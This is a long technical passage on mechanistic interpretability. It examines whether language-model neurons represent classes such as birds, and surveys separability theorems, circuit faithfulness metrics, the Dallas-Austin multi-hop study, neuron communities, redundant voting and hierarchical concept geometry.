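Recall and precision measure how well a unit matches a class. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways a unit can match a class and proves when each is possible. The paper considers the simplest kind of SAE unit, which is active on an input vector $x$ when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, with learned $w$ and $b$ as in a GPT-2 neuron. It identifies a concept with its extension, the set of things the concept applies to. For a language model, the concept of a bird is then the set $C$ of activation vectors the model produces at mentions of birds. Let $X$ be the set of all vectors in the data, and $\theta$ the set of vectors in $X$ on which the unit is active.

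- **Detection** requires $\mu(C \setminus \theta) = 0$, where $\mu$ weights the vectors by how probable they are. In other words, the unit covers the whole class, except perhaps for members with zero probability.
- **Separation** requires the unit to be active on every vector in $C$ and on no other vector in $X$.
- **Approximation** requires $\nu(C \,\Delta\, \tilde\theta) \le \varepsilon$. Here $\tilde\theta$ is the unit's active region in the whole space of possible vectors, including those that no text in the data produced, and $\nu$ is a probability measure on that space. The set $C \,\Delta\, \tilde\theta$ contains the members that the unit misses and the non-members that it wrongly includes.

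Detection alone is easy, because a unit that is always active detects every class. Separation is the "all and only" standard that Huang and colleagues applied to descriptions.

Imperfect separation needs a careful measure. Zhang and colleagues define the error as the total weight of the mismatches, $\mu(C \,\Delta\, \theta)$, but for a rare class this number can favour a useless unit. If the collection in the earlier example has 100,000 tokens, the bird neuron misses 20 bird mentions and wrongly includes 320 other tokens, an error of 0.34 per cent. A unit that is never active misses all 100 bird mentions and makes no other mistake, so its error is only 0.1 per cent. The experiments in the paper therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

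$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m}$$

Here $h$ is the number of members on which the unit is active, and $m$ is the number of mismatches. The bird neuron scores $160/500 = 0.32$, and the unit that is never active scores 0.

### What one boundary can separate

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single unit can separate a class if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(X \setminus C)} = \varnothing.$$

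$\text{Conv}$ is the convex hull of a set, the smallest region that contains the set and the straight line between any two points in the region. The bar adds the region's limit points, which changes nothing when the data are finite.

In two dimensions, each vector is like a pin in a board. A rubber band around the members' pins encloses their convex hull, and a second band encloses the hull of the non-members. The unit's boundary is a straight line across the board, and the unit is active on one side of it. If all the members are on that side, so is everything inside their band, because a straight segment between two points on one side never crosses the boundary. The same holds for the non-members on the other side. A line can therefore separate the two groups only if their hulls don't overlap, since a point in the overlap would have to be on both sides. When the hulls don't overlap, there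 is always room for a line between them.

This matters most when one class is part of a larger one. Suppose mentions of robins produce the vector (0, 0), and mentions of four other kinds of bird produce (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). All five might be far from fish, so a single line could separate birds from fish. But no line separates robins from the other birds, because robins are inside the square that the others form. The typical member of a class might well be surrounded by less typical members like this.

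Two units together can pick out robins, even though one unit alone cannot. Suppose the first is active when $x + y < 0.5$ and the second when $x + y > -0.5$, where $x$ and $y$ are now the two coordinates. Only robins activate both units, but someone who labelled the units separately would call both polysemantic, because each is also active on two other kinds of bird.

Even a combination of many units sometimes fails to separate a class. If a researcher counts the class as present only when all the chosen units are active, the region where this happens is convex. The combination can therefore separate the class only if the convex hull of its members contains no non-members. In the example, no such combination separates "birds other than robins", because the hull of the four other kinds contains the robins. The same could happen with flightless birds if penguins and ostriches were on opposite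 sides of ducks.

The two-dimensional picture makes separation look harder than it usually is. If we add a third coordinate that is 1 for robins and 0 for the other birds, a flat surface separates them. In 4,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two groups with a total of up to 4,001 points, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. So finding a boundary that separates a few hundred bird mentions from a few hundred other tokens proves very little. The theorem also concerns only whether a suitable unit could exist, not whether training will produce one.

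The theorem also does not apply directly to every neuron. A GPT-2 neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, as the theorem assumes. But a gated neuron in a Llama model has a positive activation whenever its two dot products have the same sign, so its positive region is two opposite wedges, which a single flat boundary cannot mark off.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theory on SAEs that they trained on artificial clusters in two dimensions. A single unit could perfectly separate a cluster at the edge. But in an SAE with an average of nine active units per input, the best single unit for that cluster had an F1 score of 0.475, while three units together reached 0.996. For a cluster surrounded by others, one unit reached 0.405 and seven together reached 0.887. So when a class needs several units, the geometry may require them, or training may have placed the units' boundaries poorly.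 Combining units helped less on real text, where using three units raised the F1 score for sentences from one-star Yelp reviews from 0.541 to 0.590.

Approximation is harder than separation, because a unit that separates birds from everything else in the data may still be active on large regions that contain no data. If new text produces vectors in those regions, the unit will be active on things that aren't birds. More boundaries can enclose the class more tightly. For a smooth convex class in $r$ dimensions, the guaranteed error with $m$ units shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of units divides that bound by four in two dimensions, but lowers it by only about 1.4 per cent in 101 dimensions.

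A label can pass a test and still describe the wrong set. Zhang and colleagues showed this in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, using the first letters of tokens as classes because it is clear which tokens begin with "b". For each letter and each of 36 SAEs, they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens in the class. Only 5 per cent of these units closely matched their letter. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a "b" anywhere near the start. A rule describing this unit scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Since this happened even with a clearly defined class, a good score for "birds" on a sample of held-back text is weak evidence of separation.

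### Labels from an ontology

A short description in English can leave it unclear what a label covers. Concept induction produces labels in a description logic, a formal language for writing ontologies, so their meanings are exact. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used it to label neurons in an image classifier but did not test it on a language model.

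The method needs a set of positive examples $P$, a set of negative examples $N$ and a knowledge base $K$ that contains facts about both. It searches for a class expression $E$ such that

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for every } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(n) \text{ for every } n \in N.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails", so the knowledge base must imply that every positive example belongs to the class and must not imply this of any negative example. If no expression meets both conditions, the program ranks expressions by coverage, the proportion of examples they handle correctly.

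Dalal and colleagues trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined the 64 neurons in a layer near its output. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation, and the negative examples produced at most 20 per cent. They left out the images in between, where a label is most likely to be wrong. The knowledge base was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. People had already listed the objects in each image, and the program linked each object to the class of the same name.

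The program returned "cross_walk" for one neuron. The researchers then searched for new pictures of crosswalks and found that 165 out of 186, or 88.7 per cent, activated the neuron. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the new pictures activated its neuron, and 20 neurons had labels that met this threshold. On a further set of images, 19 of the 20 neurons had significantly higher activations for their own label than for the others. GPT-4, working from lists of the objects in the images, produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, but only 14 of those labels were distinct, compared with 19 for concept induction.

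The confirmation test requires a minimum recall but no minimum precision. The crosswalk neuron was also active on 28.9 per cent of the images for other labels. If one image in a hundred showed a crosswalk and these rates held, only about 3 per cent of the images that activated the neuron would show one. The second test doesn't ensure precision either, since a neuron can have higher activations for crosswalks on average and still be active on many other things. The program's third choice for the same neuron was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993, and 48 per cent of the new images of bushes activated the neuron.

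The choice of negative examples also affects how general a label is. Suppose someone adapted the method to text and used passages about robins and sparrows as positive examples. If the negative examples were all about contracts and cookery, Bird and Animal would have the same coverage, because the knowledge base implies that robins and sparrows are both birds and animals. Only negative examples about other animals, such as trout or horses, would favour Bird. To tell whether a neuron stands for a class or its superclass, a researcher therefore has to include negative examples that belong to the superclass but not the class.

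In concept induction, the labelling tool does all the logical inference. The image network received only pixels, not the lists of objects or the class hierarchy. When the tool infers that an image with a crosswalk also contains a member of some broader class, it uses a link in the hierarchy, and labelling a neuron does not add that link to the network. Concept induction is therefore a good way to state precisely which class a neuron might represent, but the label's superclasses in an ontology are no evidence that the network relates the classes in the same way.

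### One pattern or several?

Researchers disagree about why so many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One explanation is superposition. Another, given in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the choice of axes is largely arbitrary, so we should not expect any single axis to have a meaning. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about rotated features. As an example, the 2026 paper cites an image network in which Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found one neuron that was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another that was highly active on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

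Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that many such neurons respond to one coherent pattern that observers have missed. The main example in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped make it a standard example of a polysemantic neuron in a 2020 paper, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The old description, "cats and cars", explains none of this, so the new one is better. Still, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify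 that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and picks up related ones during training. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron, in a large language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

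He also estimated how common such neurons are. He counted by pole, which is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both positive and negative activations has two. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. Sampling error alone could shift that figure by about 4 percentage points either way.

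The same article contrasts the 70 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. Both figures concern the same model, but they measure different things. The 1.7 per cent matches the proportion of neurons for which GPT-4's description accounted for more than half of the variance in activation. The 70 per cent is the proportion that Cammarata, using newer AI tools, judges to have one main meaning. A neuron could meet the second standard but not the first if its main meaning covered its strongest activations while the weaker ones followed no simple pattern. The contrast between 1.7 and 90 per cent is even less informative because it also involves two different models, and thezvi rejects it as a like-for-like comparison. Measuring progress would require scoring the new descriptions by how well they predict activations on new text. Goodfire's technical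 companion paper, which was not yet out when the essay appeared, could provide such scores.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. This objection matters a great deal for syllogisms because Barbara requires premises that hold without exception. A neuron that responds mostly to birds and a little to aircraft and feather pillows could reasonably be said to have one main job, but "everything that activates this neuron is an animal" would still be false.

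Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues count the set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept, so a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for. Michael Pichat and colleagues take a similar view in a series of exploratory papers from 2024 and 2025, treating each neuron as a category whose members are the tokens that activate it most strongly. Under that definition, every neuron represents a category and no experiment could show otherwise, but this leaves open whether any neuron represents the category of birds. Using only the strongest tokens also leaves out weak activations, where labels tend to fail.

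Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, his examples give little support to the idea that neurons are class concepts. When he can't understand a neuron, he often tries to describe it without using groups of nouns, as when "cats and cars" becomes "V shapes". But the terms of a syllogism are nearly always nouns. The InceptionV1 neuron represented two classes badly under the old description. It now represents a shape that some members of both classes have, and nothing about being a cat or a car follows from that. His language neurons detect strings of letters such as "iy" and "pr", or a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. These may all be coherent patterns, but none is a class like robins, birds or animals.

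## When a neuron counts as a step in a computation

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active on every mention of a bird and on nothing else. The label "birds" would be correct, but the neuron might still contribute nothing when the model completes the robin syllogism if later layers don't use the vector it adds to the residual stream. To call the neuron a step in the inference, the researcher has to change its activation and check whether the answer changes.

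### Reading a neuron and using it

A car's speedometer shows the speed, but pushing the needle down doesn't slow the car. Similarly, if a neuron's activation predicts whether the text mentions a bird, an observer can read that information from the neuron, but the model uses the neuron only if changing its activation changes the output.

Even if disabling a neuron that responds to birds changes the model's answer, the model may not be using it to represent birds, because damage to almost any highly active part of a network can change an answer. A better test is to replace the neuron's activation with one that has a different meaning. Suppose a model completes "Wugs are birds, so wugs are covered in..." with "feathers". If a researcher gives a group of neurons the values they have on text about fish, and the model switches to "scales", the group probably carries the information about which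 class wugs belong to.

The information an observer can read from a model's activations often differs from the information the model uses. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five language models a record with a web domain and its IP address, and had them copy one of the two. They then ranked the single coordinates of important attention heads, first by how well a coordinate's value distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones, and then by how far the probability of the correct answer fell when they set the coordinate to zero. The two rankings had the same top coordinate in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not MLP neurons. The two rankings could still disagree about MLP neurons for the same reason.

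### Faithfulness and completeness

Most behaviours depend on many neurons, so researchers usually test a whole circuit. Arora and colleagues use two measures for this. Both need a number $m$ that expresses the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". The researchers measure it four times:

- $m(M)$ is its value in the intact model $M$.
- $m(C)$ is its value when every neuron outside the circuit $C$ has its average activation.
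- $m(\overline{C})$ is its value when every neuron inside the circuit has its average activation.
- $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when all the neurons have their average activations.

Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where each difference is an average over the test prompts.

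Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 5, which falls to 1 when all neurons have their average activations. With only the circuit working normally, the logit difference is 4.6, so the faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. With only the circuit disabled, it is 1.8, so the completeness is $0.8/4 = 0.2$. The circuit reproduces nine tenths of the effect, but the rest of the model can still produce a fifth of it. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

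A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and still be missing neurons. Suppose two neurons both carry the subject's number, and either one is enough to produce the full difference of 5. A circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But disabling this circuit leaves the difference at 5, because the other neuron still works, so its completeness is also 1. That is the worst possible completeness score, and it shows that the circuit has left something out.

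When the circuit consists of MLP neurons, the attention heads stay active in all these runs. A neuron circuit can therefore be faithful even if attention heads do much of the computation. This matters for syllogisms because attention heads must carry information about the terms between positions.

### Finding the neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and a circuit counts the same neuron separately at each token position. Ablating them one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs for a single prompt. Arora and colleagues instead estimate each neuron's effect with an attribution score:

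$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on one prompt, such as "The parents", and $v(x')$ is its activation on "The parent". The derivative is the rate at which $m$ changes with the activation. If the two activations are 4 and 1 and the derivative is 0.2, the neuron's score is 0.6.

The derivative describes only small changes, so the estimate can be poor when the activation changes a lot. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP (relevance patching), which calculates the derivative once, in a simplified version of the model. This version holds the following constant at their values on the prompt: the weights that attention heads give to earlier positions, the rescaling before each block, and the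 factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in the Swish function.

After this simplification, the only remaining nonlinearity is the product of the two dot products in a gated neuron. If the dot products are 3 and 2, the constant factor is about 0.95 and the activation is about 5.7. Multiplying each dot product by its derivative gives 5.7 twice, so the scores passed back to the neuron's inputs would add up to 11.4. RelP halves these scores to avoid counting every path through a gated neuron twice.

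Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons. They measured faithfulness and completeness in the original model, on four kinds of sentence. In some sentences, a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both measures. The connections between neurons were less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections for a faithfulness above 0.8.

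In the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers generally represent whether the subject is singular or plural at "secretaries" and "near". Neurons in the last layers then represent whether the verb should be singular or plural at "cars", where the model has to predict the verb. The automatic labels are a poor guide to what these neurons represent. For one neuron in layer 17, the labels connect the plural with negative activations, but the researchers looked at its strongest examples and found positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. Getting the sign wrong would reverse the neuron's predicted effect.

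### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A syllogism connects two premises, so a task with an intermediate step is a closer comparison than verb agreement, which requires the model to carry one piece of information forward. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first retrieve Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct connection between Dallas and Austin.

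Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they trained to replace the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They traced how these features influenced one another and the answer, and grouped related features. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both routes at once.

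To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time, having chosen and named the groups beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features that favour naming a capital. Suppressing "capital" weakened those features but had little effect on "Texas". They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because the researchers could predict the new answer from the meaning of the features they inserted. However, this example is one of the method's successes, and they say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

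Arora and colleagues repeated the study with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about state capitals. For each question, they traced attribution from the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of those logits. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and from these they picked by hand the 23 described earlier, using labels that Choi and colleagues produced for the model in 2024. The six groups were "Dallas" and "Texas" with two neurons each, "capital" and "state" with six each, "say a capital" with four, and "say Austin" with three.

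Some neurons have labels that only loosely match the name of their group. According to the labels, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "capital" neurons is about Washington, D.C., and one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they fitted an explanation of the task, and left 234 other high-scoring neurons out of the groups.

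They also removed 12 neurons from the traced circuits by hand. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no task-specific information. An observer can read little about Dallas from them, but the model may depend on them heavily, which is the reverse of the speedometer needle.

Arora and colleagues tested the six groups by multiplying the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model still named a state capital, but of a different state, as one would expect if these neurons carry the identity of the state. This is weaker evidence than the answer "Sacramento", because the researchers did not choose the new state in advance. They also selected one multiplier for each group, and a negative multiplier reverses the sign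 of an activation, which can have its own meaning in a gated neuron.

A single neuron can be a step in a computation without being a concept of anything the computation is about. One example is a layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group, whose label describes the word "is" in text about state capitals. Rescaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Since it affects questions about many states, it can't stand for any one of them. It seems to be part of the operation that gets from a state to its capital.

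Choosing and grouping neurons by hand leaves room for wishful thinking, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure in *ADAG*. Their program groups neurons that depend on the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the possible answers, and a language model then describes each group. They divided the neurons from the state-capital questions into 64 groups and set the neurons in each group to zero in turn. On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Removing a group described as "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Removing "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the beginning of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1 per cent. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

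"Austin" was still the most probable answer after the program removed the neurons for Dallas and Texas. The shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model could explain this, but so could other neurons that carry the same information about Texas.

The automated study scored descriptions of eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. Each score measured how well a simulator could use the description to predict which words in the prompt drive the group. The "state" group scored highest, at 0.98. This adds to the puzzle about "state", because the group whose inputs are easiest to describe is also the one that failed to change the top answer in the earlier experiment.

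### Is "Texas" a middle term?

Texas plays a similar role in this task to "birds" in the robin syllogism. It connects Dallas with Austin but appears in neither the question nor the answer, much as "birds" connects robins with animals but does not appear in the conclusion. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues call such an intermediate a bridge entity in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* In their example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

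But the logic is different. The Dallas question requires the model to apply one function to the result of another:

$$\text{capital}(\text{state}(\text{Dallas})) = \text{capital}(\text{Texas}) = \text{Austin}$$

Texas, Dallas and Austin are individuals, while Barbara relates three classes. The question also depends on two different relations, since Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. Barbara uses only inclusion, which is transitive, so if all robins are birds and all birds are animals, all robins are animals. Being the capital of something is not transitive, and the answer "Austin" doesn't require it to be. The question contains no quantifier, so it doesn't involve the difference between "all birds are animals" and "some birds are animals". The prompt states neither fact about the three places, so the model has to retrieve both, as in an argument with unstated premises.

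Someone could object that the example fits the form of Barbara after some rewording:

> All places in Texas are places in a state whose capital is Austin.
> Dallas is a place in Texas.
> Therefore, Dallas is a place in a state whose capital is Austin.

Traditional logicians often treated a name such as "Dallas" as a term that covers everything it names, in this case a single city. The middle term is now the class of places in Texas. One of the "Dallas" neurons fits this class better than it fits Dallas, since its label mentions various places in Texas.

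The rewording shows that a person could reach the answer by a syllogism, not that the model does. A model that retrieves a fact about one individual, Texas, would respond to all the interventions above just like a model that uses a general premise about every place in Texas. Questions with exceptions might distinguish them. For example, most of Texas is on Central Time, but El Paso is on Mountain Time. A model that retrieves the usual time zone of Texas would give the wrong answer for El Paso, whereas a reasoner that requires the premise "All places in Texas are on Central Time" would find it false. State capitals have no such exceptions, so answers to the 50 questions can't distinguish the two.

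The experiments are still relevant to syllogisms because they show that researchers can find an intermediate step and change the answer by altering it. A similar experiment could replace the intermediate step "bird" with "fish" while the model works through an argument about wugs. Success would show that the model uses a representation of the class, but the model could be relying on an association between birds and feathers just as easily as on the general premise that all birds have feathers.

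### A search without a chosen task

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the neurons instead of choosing a task, and with it the steps to look for. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution for the predicted token. They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

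The researchers tested the communities on new prompts. To measure the effect of an intervention, they compared the model's original probabilities for the next token, $p$, with the probabilities afterwards, $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $w$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero if nothing changes. With natural logarithms, if the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82 per cent, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to about 50 per cent. A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

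- Setting the community's neurons to zero produces a divergence of at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
- Setting the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero produces a divergence of at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.
- Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, including the community, produces a divergence of at least 0.7, so the layers are necessary.

The last test checks that the prediction depends on the layer's MLP neurons at all. If it did not, any few of them would be enough to preserve it.

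In the tests for sufficiency and for layers, the researchers leave 17 "always on" neurons working. Each is among the five most important neurons in its layer on more than a fifth of the prompts. A community that passes the sufficiency test is therefore sufficient only together with these neurons.

Their main example is a community of six neurons in six layers that favours words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When the researchers kept those six plus four always-on neurons and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. Three of the four always-on neurons that this circuit depends on are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand from the circuit for Dallas.

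For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the community it is "crucial". The community connects a property of the last word with a property of the next one, and does not seem to represent a kind of thing in the world.

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. This standard is lenient, because a community only has to account for what a single layer contributes. The share falls to 8.7 per cent when the same community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. In a smaller experiment under the one-layer standard, communities with randomly exchanged neurons reached about 3 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones. So the method finds real structure, but it leaves about nine in ten predictions unexplained. Some of those predictions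 may depend on many neurons at once, and others on small communities that the method missed.

Shilov and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to sort 5,281 communities by function. The last column gives each group's share of the prompts these communities explain.

| Function | Example | Communities | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
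| Token suppression | Making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Word completion | Finishing a word that begins with "arch" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Favouring vocabulary about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adding numbers, copying a name | 3.7% | 2.9% |
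| Other | No clear common function | 5.3% | 2.5% |

None of these functions, nor any of the more than 20 finer categories behind them, is class inclusion. The topic communities come closest in subject matter, but a community for bird-related words would presumably make "nest" more likely as well as "robin", even though a nest is not a bird.

This is only weak evidence that the model has no small group of neurons for class inclusion. The researchers wrote the list of categories themselves, so GPT-5.6 Terra might have put such a group under factual recall. Web pages and encyclopedia articles also rarely leave a reader to complete a syllogism. And the method examines neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so in the robin example it would miss anything neurons do at "robins" or at either mention of "birds".

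When a syllogism states both premises, the communities of neurons that copy names may matter more than any bird neuron. In one example, a text mentions a file called "Delta.exe" and later reaches a point where the name should appear again. The model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but it predicts "location" after a community of seven neurons is removed. A community like this could help produce the right answer to the syllogism about robins without representing any class, because "animals" already appears in the second premise.

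### When removing one neuron changes nothing

The six neurons for "an" also show how an ablation experiment can mislead. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passes the tests, and disabled the other neurons in the community's layers except the always-on ones. They tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of them left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so a researcher who removed them one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

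Their contributions are unequal, however. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding the one in layer 5 reduces it to 0.07. Removing those two from the full community raises the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raises it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute to the same result and can partly replace one another.

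Redundant neurons differ from the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, which change what they do when the main signal weakens. A redundant neuron need not change when its neighbour is removed, because it already supplies enough of the signal. Kadir and colleagues cite several studies that found similar redundancy among neurons that carry facts, where ablating one neuron left the fact recoverable from the others.

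In the community that copies names from the context, by contrast, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An effect this large shows that the neuron matters on those prompts, but a neuron with a small effect may still matter. Testing every combination of neurons soon becomes impractical, because 20 neurons have more than a million subsets and the circuit for Dallas has 257 neurons.

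A model might likewise have six bird neurons and give the same answer to the robin syllogism when any one of them is removed. If removing all six did change the answer, the group would count as the step in the computation. Each neuron might also fail to respond to different birds, such as penguins for one and ostriches for another. A label for any one neuron would then be too narrow for the class the group represents.

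## Whether a model represents that one class includes another

Suppose one group of neurons in a language model represents "robin" and another represents "bird". To represent the premise "all robins are birds", the model also needs a one-way connection from "robin" to "bird" that is more than an association like the one between "bird" and "nest".

### Four forms the relation could take

The model might represent that robins are birds through overlapping units. The units active on "robin" would include those active on "bird", plus some that separate robins from other birds. If the model uses the shared units, activating them on a made-up word such as "wug" should make it predict that wugs have feathers. Turning them off on "robin" should make it stop predicting this about robins. If the units overlap only because the two words occur in similar text, neither change should affect these predictions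 much.

A model could also represent the relation geometrically. The vector for "robin" might contain the vector for "bird" as a component, with both spread over so many units that no single unit stands for either class. If so, replacing the part of the "robin" vector that distinguishes birds from fish with its fish counterpart should make the model predict scales instead of feathers, but not change what it predicts about all animals, such as that they eat.

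A stored association would be a link in the weights, like the one through which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If "robin" activates "bird" through such a link, disabling it should leave the model able to recognise robins but unable to infer that they are birds. Activating "bird" directly should not activate "robin".

The model might instead work out the relation only when a question requires it, by comparing its stored information about robins with that about birds. Nothing in the model would represent "robins are birds" until it had processed both words, and a researcher could change the answer by changing the result of the comparison. A model could also combine these forms, for instance by comparing vectors whose geometry already reflects the hierarchy.

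### A class as its parent plus a difference

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what the geometric form would be at the point where a model chooses its next word. At that point, the model has one vector $\ell$ for the whole text so far and a fixed vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. The word's logit is the dot product $\ell \cdot g(y)$. The researchers first shift and rescale the vectors so that the word vectors are centred on zero and vary equally in every direction, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

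Each class can be associated with a set of words, so that the set for birds contains "robin" and "sparrow". One class is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's. A vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents the class of animals if adding it to $\ell$ makes animal words more probable without favouring one kind of animal over another. A vector that also favoured birds over fish would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

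This requirement has a strong consequence. Every animal word must have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, since otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals. All the other words must share a value too, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero. Park and colleagues scale the vector so that the value for members equals its squared length. They then prove that if class $z$ is subordinate to class $w$,

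$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0.$$

The vector for birds is therefore the vector for animals plus a perpendicular component that separates birds from other animals. The difference between the vectors for two sibling classes, such as $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{fish}}$, is also perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$.

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the class vectors be

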